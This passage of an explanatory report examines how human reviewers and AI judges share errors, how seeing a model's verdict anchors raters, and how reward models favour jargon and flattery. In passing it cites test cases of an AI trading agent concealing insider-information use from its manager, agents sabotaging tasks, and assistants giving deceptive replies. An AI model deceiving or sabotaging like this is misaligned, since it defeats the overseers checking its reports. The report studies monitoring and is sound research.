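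The comparison does not show how many of those 26 objections were right. Raters in the first study agreed with one another only slightly better than chance, and some may have changed their minds for good reason after reading the judge's explanation. The two studies also asked different questions, and agreeing that a criticism is fair may be easier than finding the fault unaided. Liang and colleagues warn that seeing the verdict probably anchored the raters, meaning that their own judgments stayed too close to it. They present the second study as a test of whether people find the judge's explanations acceptable.

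An anchored check can do further damage if developers use its results to improve the judge. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, a blog post from the University of New Hampshire, points out that many evaluation tools feed people's corrections back to the AI judge as examples. If people approve the judge's mistakes, the judge receives those mistakes as examples of correct answers.

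People could instead grade first, without seeing the verdict. According to the post, this removes anchoring, but grading long answers against a complicated rubric is hard, and people often change their criteria as they go. The post proposes that experts decide what information a good answer must contain and that the model search the answers for it. As with the evidence-only assistance described earlier, the person forms a judgment without a verdict to follow.

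Sometimes an organisation does not know that its human layer includes a model. A crowd rater who works online can paste an item into a chatbot and submit the chatbot's answer. If the chatbot and the AI judge are the same model, or make the same mistakes, the two layers agree because a model produced both answers.

The earlier example with 10 percent obfuscated items shows how much this could matter. People there missed 60 percent of the obfuscated items and 5 percent of the plain ones, and the model missed 70 and 5 percent. Suppose that raters now submit the model's verdict 30 percent of the time and judge for themselves otherwise:

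| | All raters judge for themselves | 30% of verdicts copied |
|---|---|---|
| Human layer misses | 10.5% | 10.8% |
| Joint misses, plain items | 0.25% | 1.7% |
| Joint misses, obfuscated items | 42% | 50% |
| Joint misses, all faulty items | 4.4% | 6.5% |
| Coverage | 58% | 39% |

The human layer's miss rate hardly changes, so a test of the raters' accuracy would probably not reveal the copying. But misses shared by the human layer and the judge rise by almost half overall, and become nearly seven times as common on plain items, where independent raters caught almost all of the model's occasional misses. Raters who used a different chatbot would do less harm, to the extent that its mistakes differed from the judge's.

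Scientific peer review, in which several experts assess a paper before publication, faces a similar problem. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, reports that Pangram Labs, a company that detects AI-written text, flagged 21 percent of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, as entirely AI-generated. The conference had received nearly 20,000 papers, up from about 7,000 two years earlier, and each paper averaged roughly four reviews.

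If AI-written reviews had been spread at random, about one paper in five would have had at least two of them. An editor who counted these as separate opinions might be counting one opinion twice. But detectors make mistakes, and a flagged review may express a person's own judgment in a model's words, so the figure is only indirect evidence of who did the reviewing.

### When agreement stops being evidence

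A review procedure also has to specify what happens after several reviewers agree. Yang and colleagues, whose proof about shared bias appeared earlier, distinguish two further checks. In inspection, a new reviewer says whether the existing label is right. In relabelling, a new reviewer assigns a label, which replaces the old one if they differ.

In their model, a reviewer has skill w, and a shared bias pushes the reviewer towards the existing label with strength d. The probabilities that an inspector approves the label are:

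- σ(w) if the label is right and there is no bias
- σ(−w) if the label is wrong and there is no bias
- σ(d − w) if the label is wrong and the bias favours it

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. With w = 1, an unbiased inspector approves 73 percent of right labels and 27 percent of wrong ones. With a bias of d = 2, the inspector approves 73 percent of the wrong labels too.

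A system that doesn't account for the bias multiplies the odds that the label is right by e^w, or about 2.7, after every approval, and divides them by the same number after every objection. Its confidence in a wrong label will keep growing if approvals are more common than objections, which happens whenever d is greater than w. In the example, ten inspections would typically produce about seven approvals and three objections, moving the system from even odds to about 55 to 1 in favour of the wrong label. After twenty inspections, with about fifteen approvals, the odds would be about 22,000 to 1.

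A system that allows for the bias avoids this false certainty, but it may still be unable to determine whether the label is right. When d is exactly 2w, as in the example, a right label without bias and a wrong label with bias produce approvals equally often, so the system can't tell them apart however many inspections there are. Suppose the system starts with a 70 percent chance that the label is right and an independent 30 percent chance of bias. Further inspections will rule out the other two combinations, and its confidence that the label is right will settle at 84 percent.

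A fresh label helps if the size of the bias relative to the reviewer's skill differs between labelling and inspecting. For example, a relabeller might have a skill of 1.5 and a bias of only 1, perhaps because the new procedure hides whatever misled the inspectors. This relabeller would agree with a right label 82 percent of the time and with a wrong label that the bias favours 38 percent of the time, so a disagreement would be good evidence of an error. If the bias were 3, the relabeller would agree with either label 82 percent of the time, and the fresh label would reveal no more than another inspection.

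Yang and colleagues built JABER, a system that uses this reasoning to choose the next check. They tested it on 40 factual claims, 8 of which started with the wrong label. Every reviewer was a language model. The inspecting and relabelling models received the same background note, which could be misleading. A third model, the arbitrator, did not receive the note and looked up its own evidence.

One claim stated that *The Hobbit* was not published on 21 September 1937. The book was published that day, so the starting label, "refuted", was right. But the background note gave the date as 22 September, and both the inspector and the relabeller relied on it and accepted the claim, so relabelling did not catch the error. JABER put the probability that their wrong label was correct at 76 percent. Because it allowed for the possibility that the same influence had affected both, it sent the claim to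 the arbitrator, which restored the right label.

JABER finished with no errors and a version that ignored shared bias finished with one, a difference too small to show that JABER is more accurate. A simple rule of relabeling every claim and calling the arbitrator whenever the new label differed also made no errors, but JABER cost about 30 percent less to run.

The same paper reports that repeated agreement can be nearly uninformative on difficult material. On a set of deliberately tricky comparisons between chatbot answers, later AI judgments supported the first choice 68.8 percent of the time when it was right and 68.5 percent of the time when it was wrong, so each confirmation multiplies the odds that the first choice was right by only about 1.004. On another dataset, in which judges rated how relevant documents were to a search, later judgments did help to identify wrong labels, because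 they supported right labels 17 percentage points more often than wrong ones. But the replacement labels contained more errors than the originals.

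## How often people and models miss the same items

In its simplest form, the complementarity view holds that people and models make unrelated mistakes, so the share of items both get wrong should be about the product of their error rates. The simplest shared-failure view holds that the same things fool both, so the share should be close to the lower of the two error rates. The largest direct comparison so far found a share between these two values.

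### People and models on the same items

Shi and colleagues collected judgements from people and models on 3,957 items from eight datasets. The items included puzzles, factual questions, conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone, and instructions that might be unsafe for a household robot to carry out. The 416 crowd raters made 35,613 judgements, three per item in each of three conditions, the first of which gave them no AI help. The most common of the three answers counted as the human verdict, and the most common of five as the model's.

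People were right on 62.5 percent of items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3 percent. Only the people were right on 12.7 percent, and only Claude was right on 15.5 percent. Someone who always chose the right verdict when either gave one would have scored 78.0 percent. Both were wrong on the other 22.0 percent, compared with the 13.0 percent expected if their errors were independent (the product of their error rates, 37.5 and 34.7 percent).

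People corrected 36.7 percent of Claude's errors, compared with the 62.5 percent expected if their errors were independent of the model's. They corrected 36.2 percent of the errors made by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. These figures include false alarms and wrong answers to factual questions, so they don't measure misses alone.

A second model would have helped less than the people did. On the 3,163 held-out items, the error correlation was 0.41 between people and either model, and 0.60 between the two models. Gemini and the people were about equally accurate, at 64.9 and 64.6 percent, but Gemini corrected only about 24 percent of Claude's errors, compared with about 37 percent for the people. These results support pairing a model with a person, as proponents of the complementarity view advise, but not the assumption that the two fail independently.

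In the earlier study by Xu and colleagues, people and GPT-5-mini also missed the same items more often than chance predicts. People were right on 49.9 percent of the 952 test items and the model on 68.9 percent. Both were wrong on 22.2 percent, compared with the 15.6 percent expected if their errors were independent. People were right on 29 percent of the items the model missed. Xu and colleagues describe human and AI errors as "systematically non-overlapping across task types", and people and the model did have different strengths, but their errors still overlapped.

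### Differences between tasks

The table breaks down the test items in the study by Shi and colleagues by dataset. The fourth column multiplies the two error rates.

| Task and dataset | People wrong | Claude wrong | Both wrong if independent | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe instructions to a robot (SafeAgentBench) | 15.3% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Factual questions (FACTS) | 19.6% | 18.8% | 3.7% | 8.8% |
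| Cultural knowledge (CulturalBench) | 29.0% | 27.2% | 7.9% | 16.3% |
| Deceptive messages (Liar's Bench) | 53.1% | 53.4% | 28.3% | 38.5% |
| Reasoning puzzles (BBEH-Safety) | 60.1% | 50.8% | 30.5% | 39.5% |
| Sabotage by AI agents (SHADE-Arena) | about 39% | 31.1% | about 12% | 15.1% |
| Which reply a user preferred (Attune) | 53.9% | 46.6% | 25.1% | 29.6% |
| When to treat groups differently (Diff-Aware) | 62.1% | 15.5% | 9.6% | 8.6% |

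People and models missed the same items more often than they would have if their errors were independent, in every dataset except the last, which had only 58 test items. The ratio of actual to expected shared misses was highest for the robot instructions, at three and a half.

Differences in difficulty between datasets explain only a small part of the overall correlation. Multiplying the human and model error rates for all items pooled together predicts joint errors on 11.7 percent of the test items. Multiplying the rates within each dataset and then averaging raises the prediction to 13.4 percent, still below the actual figure of 20.9 percent. Most of the correlation therefore comes from particular items within a task, and an organisation could not remove it by assigning whole tasks to whichever reviewer is better at them.

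Misses and false alarms also differed greatly, which the averages don't show. Among robot instructions that spelled out the objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe ones that Claude accepted, while Claude refused only 2 that people accepted. Adding human review to Claude's would therefore have blocked many more unsafe instructions than adding Claude's review to people's. Claude did better on the safe instructions, correctly accepting 15 that people refused, while people accepted only 1 that Claude refused.

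The pattern was different for an AI trading agent's reports to its manager, some of which concealed the use of insider information. Here Claude was the one that reduced misses, but it also raised many false alarms. It caught four deceptive reports that people missed, and people caught none that Claude missed. Claude wrongly flagged as deceptive 31 honest reports that people judged correctly, while people wrongly flagged two that Claude judged correctly.

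### With the model's help

In the other two conditions, raters saw some of a model's work before answering. In one, they saw three candidate answers from Claude in random order, each with a short argument and no confidence score. In the other, Gemini divided the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

| Condition | People right, all items | People right where the model was wrong | Both wrong |
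|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Claude | 62.5% | 36.7% | 22.0% |
| Candidate answers from Claude | 61.7% | 20.6% | 27.6% |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | 23.4% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% | 28.6% |

People's overall accuracy hardly changed, but they corrected far fewer of the model's errors. Going by these figures, the error correlation rose from about 0.4 to between 0.6 and 0.7, at least as high as the correlation between the two models. An organisation that tracked only its raters' accuracy would have seen it fall slightly with one method and rise slightly with the other.

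In one conversation, an assistant answered a question about eating disorders in a way that assumed the user was male. When the user then asked about their gender, the assistant replied that it had no information about it. All three raters without help recognised this reply as deceptive. Claude's candidate answers included both verdicts, each with an argument, and two of the three raters who saw them decided that the reply was not deceptive. Raters often missed the right answer even when it was on the screen. When Claude's favourite candidate was wrong and another was right, raters who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 11 percent of the time on Liar's Bench and 16 percent on Attune.

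Choosing between the verdicts afterwards did not help much either. A routing rule that replaces the model's verdict with the people's can correct the model's mistakes, but it can also overrule the model when it is right. Shi and colleagues tried several rules in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and reviewer pair. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination in hindsight, the results averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two reviewers alone.

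The rules failed partly because the models' confidence was only weakly related to whether they were right. When one Claude answer was right and another wrong, Claude stated higher confidence in the right one about 73 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. One rule for Gemini always chose the model's answer, so it was wrong on all 418 items that only the people got right. On the three datasets about deception and unsafe actions, three quite different rules all missed the same 59 percent or so of useful human corrections, compared with only 3 or 4 percent on the other five datasets.

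### How far the figures carry over

Shi and colleagues looked for datasets on which a screening model scored below 70 percent and dropped several because models did too well on them, so the 22 percent is not an estimate for an ordinary stream of content. Suppose these items made up a tenth of a stream and both reviewers judged everything else correctly. Both would then be wrong on 2.2 percent of the stream, which is about 17 times the 0.13 percent expected if their errors were independent. On the hard items alone, the ratio is less than two. People would still correct 36.7 percent of Claude's errors, so coverage is the safer figure to apply to other settings, although it too would change if the hard items were of a different kind.

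The raters were not specialists, and a trained moderator or a doctor might catch more of what a model misses in their own field. The researchers also don't know how often raters used the internet, since only the robot task explicitly prohibited outside help. If some raters consulted a chatbot, the measured overlap would be higher than it is for people working alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash are also not the strongest models their companies offer.

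The comparison between conditions is weaker than the comparison between people and models. The researchers ran each condition as a separate study and cannot show that raters were split among the studies at random. Each form of help also came from a different model, so the effect of the method cannot be separated from the effect of the model. Still, a general difference in skill between the groups would not easily explain why raters with help did better where the model was right and much worse where it was wrong.

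Such a comparison can easily go wrong, and the researchers corrected two problems in theirs. On one dataset, older ratings had given the group without help about seven votes per item instead of three, which made its majority verdicts more accurate. On another, the software that read the answers had silently discarded 26 percent of the ratings from people without help because they were typed in unexpected formats. It had discarded almost none from people whose screens restricted what they could enter.

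### Item by item

Overall rates show that people and models fail together but not what makes an item hard for both. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenes with a word missing, and changed the scenes one word at a time. In one scene, soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader decides whether the soup gets warmer or colder. In another version, the soup is on the table, which reverses the answer. People and models did well on the first version and badly on the second.

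People were right 71 percent of the time overall. Gemma 4 12B, the model that resembled them most, had trouble with the same types of scene. Across 22 combinations of topic and question format, the correlation between its results and people's accuracy was 0.89, though it was weaker for individual scenes. Details that should not matter had large effects on both people and the model. For example, 79 percent of people realised that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1 percent realised this when the scene had stew instead.

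People tended to repeat these errors, so they were not just lapses of attention. When a second group of 70 people later retook some of the questions they had got wrong, an error the first time made another error about 3.8 times as likely. To look for a cause, the researchers disabled parts of the models. Disabling the parts most sensitive to a scene's specific content, such as which object was on the table, reduced the models' resemblance to people more than disabling the parts most sensitive to its abstract structure. This suggests that models share the errors because they respond to familiar combinations of details, though nobody can run the same test on people.

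The strongest models resembled people less because they avoided mistakes that people made. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90 percent of the time. Even if people had also made every one of its errors, it would still have answered correctly about two-thirds of the items people missed. The shared-failure view is therefore weaker when a strong model checks people than when people check a strong model, because these results don't show how many of the model's errors people would notice.

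In the riddle benchmark *CulturalRiddles*, two native speakers and two AI judges each marked about 4,000 riddle answers as correct or incorrect. The native speakers disagreed with each other on 27 percent of the answers where the AI judges disagreed, 8.4 times the rate on answers where the AI judges agreed. The people and the models worked separately, so the link probably reflects difficulty in the answers themselves.

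An organisation could send people the items on which two AI judges disagree. But people's own verdicts are least reliable on those items, so one person's decision would be less conclusive than it seems.

### When the answer key is wrong

All these comparisons need a standard of correctness. Several of the studies described earlier use human labels as that standard, so they don't count a joint miss when the labellers missed the item too.

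Pietroń, Gampel and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, checked some of the labels that seven crowd workers had given to sentences from online debates. The workers had labelled each sentence as an argument for a position, an argument against it, or neither. In a sample of 200 sentences about the minimum wage, the answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o differed from the labels on 31. The researchers reread those sentences and found that the label was wrong in 13 cases (41.9 percent). Answers from another OpenAI model, o3-mini, differed on 35 sentences, and the label was wrong in 10 of them (28.6 percent).

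Correcting these labels would raise GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.5 to 91 percent. Pietroń and colleagues warn against accepting that figure because they did not check the 169 sentences on which the model and the labels agreed. They suspect that shared errors are rare there, since those sentences are probably easier. If 8 of the 169 labels were wrong, the model's true accuracy would be 87 percent. Those 8 sentences would matter most for layered review, because the model and the labels would both be wrong about them.

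Errors in an answer key can hide many joint misses, as the earlier invented example shows. Of the 1,000 faulty items, 100 were obfuscated, and a person and a model both missed 44. Suppose another person labels the items with the same miss rates, 60 percent on obfuscated items and 5 percent on plain ones, and makes errors independently on each item. This labeller would mark about 25 of the 44 joint misses as sound. The other 19 would be 2.1 percent of the items labelled faulty, less than half the true joint-miss rate of 4.4 percent. Taking the majority of three such labellers would lower the measured rate further, to 1.8 percent, because a majority marks obfuscated items as sound even more often than one labeller does.

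Wrong labels can also make the overlap look too large, because two correct answers count as a joint error when the label is wrong. Shi and colleagues found an example in which an AI agent had leaked data, and both a model and the raters called it suspicious. The raters seemed to have followed the model into an error because their answer didn't match the label. But the label appeared to record whether the sabotage had succeeded, not whether the agent had behaved suspiciously. The study required at least 90 percent of a dataset's labels to be correct, so wrong labels could account for at most 10 of the 22 percentage points, if a tenth of the labels were wrong and both reviewers were right on all of those items.

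Rao and Callison-Burch found confident errors in different kinds of AI judge, and the errors stayed correlated when the researchers switched to each company's more advanced version. Here too, it is unclear whether the judges or the human ratings were at fault.

Shared labels cannot explain overlapping errors in forecasting, because forecasts are checked against what actually happens. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared people's and language models' predictions of future events and the results of social science experiments. The errors of people and models were positively correlated. Telling the models to concentrate on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

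The paper also works out what shared errors cost someone who doesn't know exactly how good the model is. Let δ be the smallest covariance between the model's forecast and the truth that the person considers possible, and γ the largest covariance between the model's errors and the person's own. Giving the model's forecast some weight is guaranteed to improve on the person's forecast alone only if

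γ < δ × (share of the variance in the person's forecasts that is noise)

For example, if δ is 0.4 and half of the variance in the person's forecasts is noise, γ must be below 0.2. If the person is a better forecaster and only a fifth of the variance is noise, γ must be below 0.08. The more skilled the person, the smaller the shared error must be for the combination to help. If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, any model with a known minimum of skill helps. The result applies to numerical forecasts judged by squared error, so it is only a general warning for accept-or-reject decisions.

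### Seeded items

An organisation that reviews content usually cannot wait for events to reveal which items are faulty, but it can create seeded items, whose faults are known because someone put them there. The invented recommendations in real discharge summaries were seeded faults, and moving the soup from the stove to the table works in a similar way. The label does not depend on anyone spotting the fault, so a fault that every reviewer misses still counts.

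Suppose an organisation mixes 1,000 seeded items into its normal stream, and the person and the model each judge all of them without seeing the other's verdict. The person misses 105, the model misses 115, and both miss 44. The 95 percent range for the joint-miss rate is approximately

4.4% ± 1.96 × √(0.044 × 0.956 / 1000) = 4.4% ± 1.3%

or roughly 3 to 6 percent. Independence predicts 1.2 percent (10.5 percent of 11.5 percent). Allowing for chance in the two individual miss rates, that prediction could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 1.5 percent, still well below the measured range. The organisation can therefore rule out independence for these items. It can also estimate coverage: the model caught 61 of the person's 105 misses, or 58 percent, with a range of about 49 to 68 percent.

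A test with only 100 seeded items would be too small to show whether people and models miss items independently. With 4 joint misses, the range for the true joint miss rate would be about 1 to 10 percent, which includes the rate predicted by independence. Even finding no joint misses would be compatible with a true rate of about 3 percent.

The result is only as representative as the seeded faults. If 10 percent of the seeded faults are obfuscated but the real share is 30 percent, the test will make the layers look better than they are. The organisation should therefore report results for each kind of fault separately and combine them using its best estimate of the real mix. That estimate is uncertain, because obfuscated faults are the ones its reviewers are most likely to have missed. Seeded faults can also be easier to notice than real ones, for instance if an inserted sentence differs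 in style from the rest of the document.

Each seeded item needs an acceptable counterpart that is as similar as possible, so that a reviewer who rejects more items does not appear more skilful. Reviewers should not know which items are seeded, and the organisation has to remove the seeded items before they reach the public or a training set. The same items could also be used to compare different pairs of reviewers, and to compare people who see the model's verdict with people who don't, as suggested earlier.

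## Jargon, polish and vague wording

An organisation needs separate results for each kind of fault, partly because people and models respond differently to wording that sounds expert. Psychologists have found that such wording can impress human readers or put them off, depending partly on what the reader knows.

### A sentence of irrelevant science

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, asked 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees to read two abstracts from published papers and rate the quality of the research in each from 0 to 100. One abstract was about food sharing among islanders who fish and hunt turtles, and the other was about the job prospects of people with a criminal record. Eriksson had added a sentence with an irrelevant equation to one of the two, chosen at random. The sentence came from a paper on reaction times.

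| Field of degree | People | Average gain from the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 points |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 points |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 points |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 points |
| Everyone | 200 | 4.7 points |

People with degrees in mathematics, science or technology were not impressed. Eriksson also counts medical graduates as unaffected, but 16 people are too few to show this, since their true average gain could be anywhere from about −5.5 to 11.5 points. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100.

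Weisberg and colleagues found a similar effect with neuroscience in 2008. Their participants read about a psychological finding, for example that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it, and then rated an explanation of it. Good explanations gave a reason, such as that people have trouble taking another point of view, while bad ones only restated the finding. Some of each kind also included irrelevant mentions of brain scans and the frontal lobe. According to *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024), these mentions raised the ratings of bad explanations among 81 novices and 22 students in a neuroscience class, but not among 48 experts. The experts rated good explanations lower when the irrelevant neuroscience was included.

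*Idea Technology and Ideology* recounts other experiments by Weisberg's group that come closer to a reviewer's mistake. When people had to choose between a good explanation and a bad one, they usually chose the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience. Any reference to the brain had the same effect, with or without technical terms. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) describes a study in which adding a brain image to neuroscience text made no further difference.

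Väth and colleagues repeated the 2008 study online with 430 participants, ranging from people with no high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. The less expertise people had, the more the irrelevant neuroscience raised their ratings. The published estimates imply that people with only a high school diploma would have rated a restatement with a sentence about brain scans about as highly as a good explanation without one. The sentence stopped raising ratings at a level of expertise slightly above a natural science degree, and it lowered ratings among neuroscientists. These are rough estimates, because the statistical model assumes that each step in expertise has the same effect.

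However, expertise did not clearly improve people's ability to tell good explanations from bad ones. Some academics with years of experience gave high ratings to explanations that only restated what they were meant to explain. A specialist may therefore ignore the jargon and still approve an empty explanation.

The effect of irrelevant science on untrained readers is probably real but small. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild effect of neuroscience. The effect did not appear in their own classroom trials, where 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of a single finding and liked the good explanation best without the neuroscience.

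The results are less consistent when the irrelevant information comes from other sciences, such as chemistry in an explanation of something biological. In *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) could not reproduce the effect in three preregistered experiments, and they suggest that it may be changing over time. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists another failed replication under *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*. That replication may have been a weak test, though, because it also found no clear preference for good explanations over bad ones, which was a particularly strong result in the original study.

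### Long words and smooth prose

The experiments in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) suggest that difficult words make a text less impressive to readers, although one irrelevant sentence can impress them. Yet 86.4 percent of the 110 Stanford undergraduates surveyed admitted that they had used complicated language to make an essay seem more valid or intelligent.

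In Oppenheimer's first experiment, 71 students each read an extract from a graduate school application and decided whether to admit the writer. Oppenheimer left some extracts unchanged, and in others he replaced every noun, verb and adjective, or every third one, with the longest suitable synonym in a thesaurus. On a scale from −7 (confident rejection) to 7 (confident admission), the original extracts averaged 0.67, the moderately altered ones −0.17 and the fully altered ones −2.1.

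Oppenheimer tested whether long words had lowered ratings only because replacing words mechanically made the writing worse. He compared two published translations of the same paragraph by Descartes, and readers of the simpler one thought the author more intelligent. He also used a thesaurus to replace the long words in a sociology abstract with shorter ones. The author's rated intelligence rose from 4.26 to 4.80 on a seven-point scale, whereas it should have fallen if mechanical replacement were the problem.

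All three results are borderline. In a two-sided test, chance alone would produce differences this large about 9, 6 and 5 percent of the time. But all three differences are in the same direction, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) later found that people usually prefer a chatbot's answer without the jargon.

The amount of expert wording may explain why it impressed readers in some studies and put them off in others. Eriksson added one sentence to an otherwise readable abstract. Oppenheimer used long words throughout the text, which made it harder to understand, and he thinks this is why readers marked it down. In his first experiment, average ratings fell as the number of long words rose, but even the moderately altered extracts had them throughout. None of these studies compared a single technical sentence with jargon throughout the same text, so this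 explanation is only plausible.

Oppenheimer's explanation also implies that polish and jargon have opposite effects, because polish makes a text easier to read and jargon makes it harder. He cites earlier research in which statements that were easier to process seemed more likely to be true. Smooth, simple prose may therefore hide a false claim from human reviewers better than technical vocabulary does, and chatbots write smoothly whether or not they are right.

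*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this among three evaluators who judged chatbot answers over three rounds. The last round included questions about things that did not exist. When asked about an invented summit in Brussels, Google's Gemini described its outcomes and cited credible references on related topics. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on fluency and form and let some well-written errors pass. They also confused criteria such as correctness and relevance. All three evaluators were members of the research team, so the study illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is.

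### Statements without meaning

Some sentences sound deep but mean nothing. Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, made such statements by randomly arranging buzzwords into grammatical sentences. One such statement is "Consciousness is the growth of coherence, and of us."

In one experiment, 198 people rated how profound meaningless statements were, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very). The average was 2.56, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound. People rated these statements above mundane ones and below motivational sayings. Those who had higher verbal intelligence and tended to deliberate more were better at recognizing the statements as meaningless.

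*Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and several smaller models on the same statements. GPT-4 rated the meaningless statements 3.70 on average, more than a point higher than people did. Asking it to reason step by step made no clear difference, but showing it one or three rated examples brought its ratings close to people's.

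GPT-4 overrated the mundane and motivational statements about as much as the meaningless ones. This looks more like general leniency than a particular problem with empty language, and an organisation could correct for it by setting a higher passing score. That would not work for most of the smaller models, which overrated the meaningless statements more than the mundane and motivational ones. Tk-Instruct, by contrast, underrated even the motivational statements.

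These models are several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Two other findings may matter more for layered review. The models and people tended to rate the same statements higher, so they differed more in strictness than in which statements they rated as deeper. Also, the version of Meta's Llama 2 trained on human feedback gave higher ratings than the version without that training. Herrera-Berg and colleagues take this as a hint that such training makes models more credulous.

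### Five features, one at a time

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared people and models on pairs of chatbot answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, flattery or vagueness. Each feature had 100 pairs. To make a pair, GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it with more of the feature, and then rewrote that version with less. The comparison used only the two rewritten versions, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

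In one illustration, a plain answer says that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight, while the jargon version says that physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". They make much the same point, so a reader who understands both gains little from the technical terms.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For most features the judges were crowd raters who had passed a test for AI-related work. The vagueness pairs concerned research on language processing and required specialist knowledge, so three of the researchers judged those themselves.

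The table shows how often the human majority, and four reward models on average, chose the answer with more of each feature. All four reward models were trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference labels.

| Feature | Reward models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
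| Flattery | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |

Overall, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 percent of pairs. The rate was above 50 percent for jargon and vagueness, but about 13 percent for structure. The three AI judges tested (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) differed most from people on length and vagueness, and chose the flattering answer about 75 to 85 percent of the time.

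The reward models were thus almost evenly split on jargon, choosing the jargon-laden answer 47.5 percent of the time, while people chose it 20.9 percent of the time. The models' choices also did not predict people's. If the two sets of choices were unrelated, they would differ on 48.5 percent of pairs, and the actual figure was slightly higher.

The published percentages also imply that when a reward model chose the jargon-laden answer in a pair, the human majority disagreed at least 80 percent of the time. When it chose the more structured answer, the majority disagreed only about 7 percent of the time. Human review could therefore correct much of a reward model's preference for jargon but almost none of its preference for lists.

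A single rater would help less than the majority vote suggests. The published agreement rates imply that all three raters agreed on only about a third of the jargon pairs. The majority chose jargon 20.9 percent of the time. If each rater had the same chance of choosing jargon on every pair, an individual rater would choose it about 30 percent of the time.

The figures for vagueness and structure need particular caution. The human judges knew the subject and purpose of the study, so their resistance to vagueness may not extend to crowd raters. For structure, the paper's appendix prints the instruction for removing flattery where the instruction for removing lists should be. This may be only a misprint, but if the researchers used that instruction, the structure pairs did not test what they were meant to.

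### How a slight leaning can grow

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the models' preferences in 2,500 pairs of answers from the Skywork data, whose preference labels they describe as human choices. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, it was labelled as preferred 54.4 percent of the time. When only one was a list, the list was labelled as preferred 65.5 percent of the time.

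Even a slight leaning in the labels can produce a strong preference in a reward model because of the way such models learn. A reward model gives each answer a score s, and training adjusts the scores to fit

P(people prefer answer 1) = σ(s₁ − s₂)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), as before. If people choose jargon 54.4 percent of the time when everything else is equal, the model fits their choices best by giving jargon a bonus of ln(0.544 / 0.456), or about 0.18. In most real pairs this is too small to matter, because differences in accuracy or helpfulness count for more. But when two answers are otherwise equally good, the bonus decides the outcome every time. The model then chooses jargon in 100 percent of such pairs, although people do so in only 54.4 percent.

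The effect can spread when a developer uses the scores to train a chatbot. Jargon slightly raises the score of any answer it doesn't otherwise harm, so training rewards the chatbot for adding it even though people barely prefer it.

Bharadwaj and colleagues argue that models amplify small patterns in their training data. Across the five features, having more of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with one strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices on the controlled pairs. But these opposite signs show the model favouring features that people slightly disfavour, rather than exaggerating a human preference.

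The individual features do not clearly show amplification either. The preference for structure rose from 65.5 percent in the training labels to 89.5 percent in the reward models, but people who judged the controlled pairs chose structured answers about as often as the models did. Isolating the feature may have strengthened the preference in both people and models. The preference for jargon fell from 54.4 percent in the training labels to 47.5 percent in the models, and to only 20.9 percent among people judging the controlled pairs.

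One reason the researchers suggest is that, in ordinary data, answers with more technical terms may also contain more useful information, and people may choose them for the information. A reward model trained on those choices may learn to treat jargon as a sign of quality. This works only while jargon and knowledge go together, so it fails when someone adds jargon alone. People who compare the versions with and without the added jargon can notice that the technical one offers nothing more.

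This complicates the idea that models inherit their raters' habits. A reward model can learn a preference from human choices that people do not share, and people are then well placed to catch its mistakes. Where people do share the preference, as they seem to for lists, adding more raters from the same population will not help.

### Retraining on counter-examples

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove the unwanted preferences. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the answer that people had rejected. Training on these pairs taught the reward model to prefer the good answer to a worse one with, for example, added jargon. They used 750 to 1,000 such pairs for most features and 500 for flattery.

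Retraining reduced the average conflict with the human majority from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, with almost no change on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The results varied by feature:

| Feature | Change in conflict with people (percentage points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
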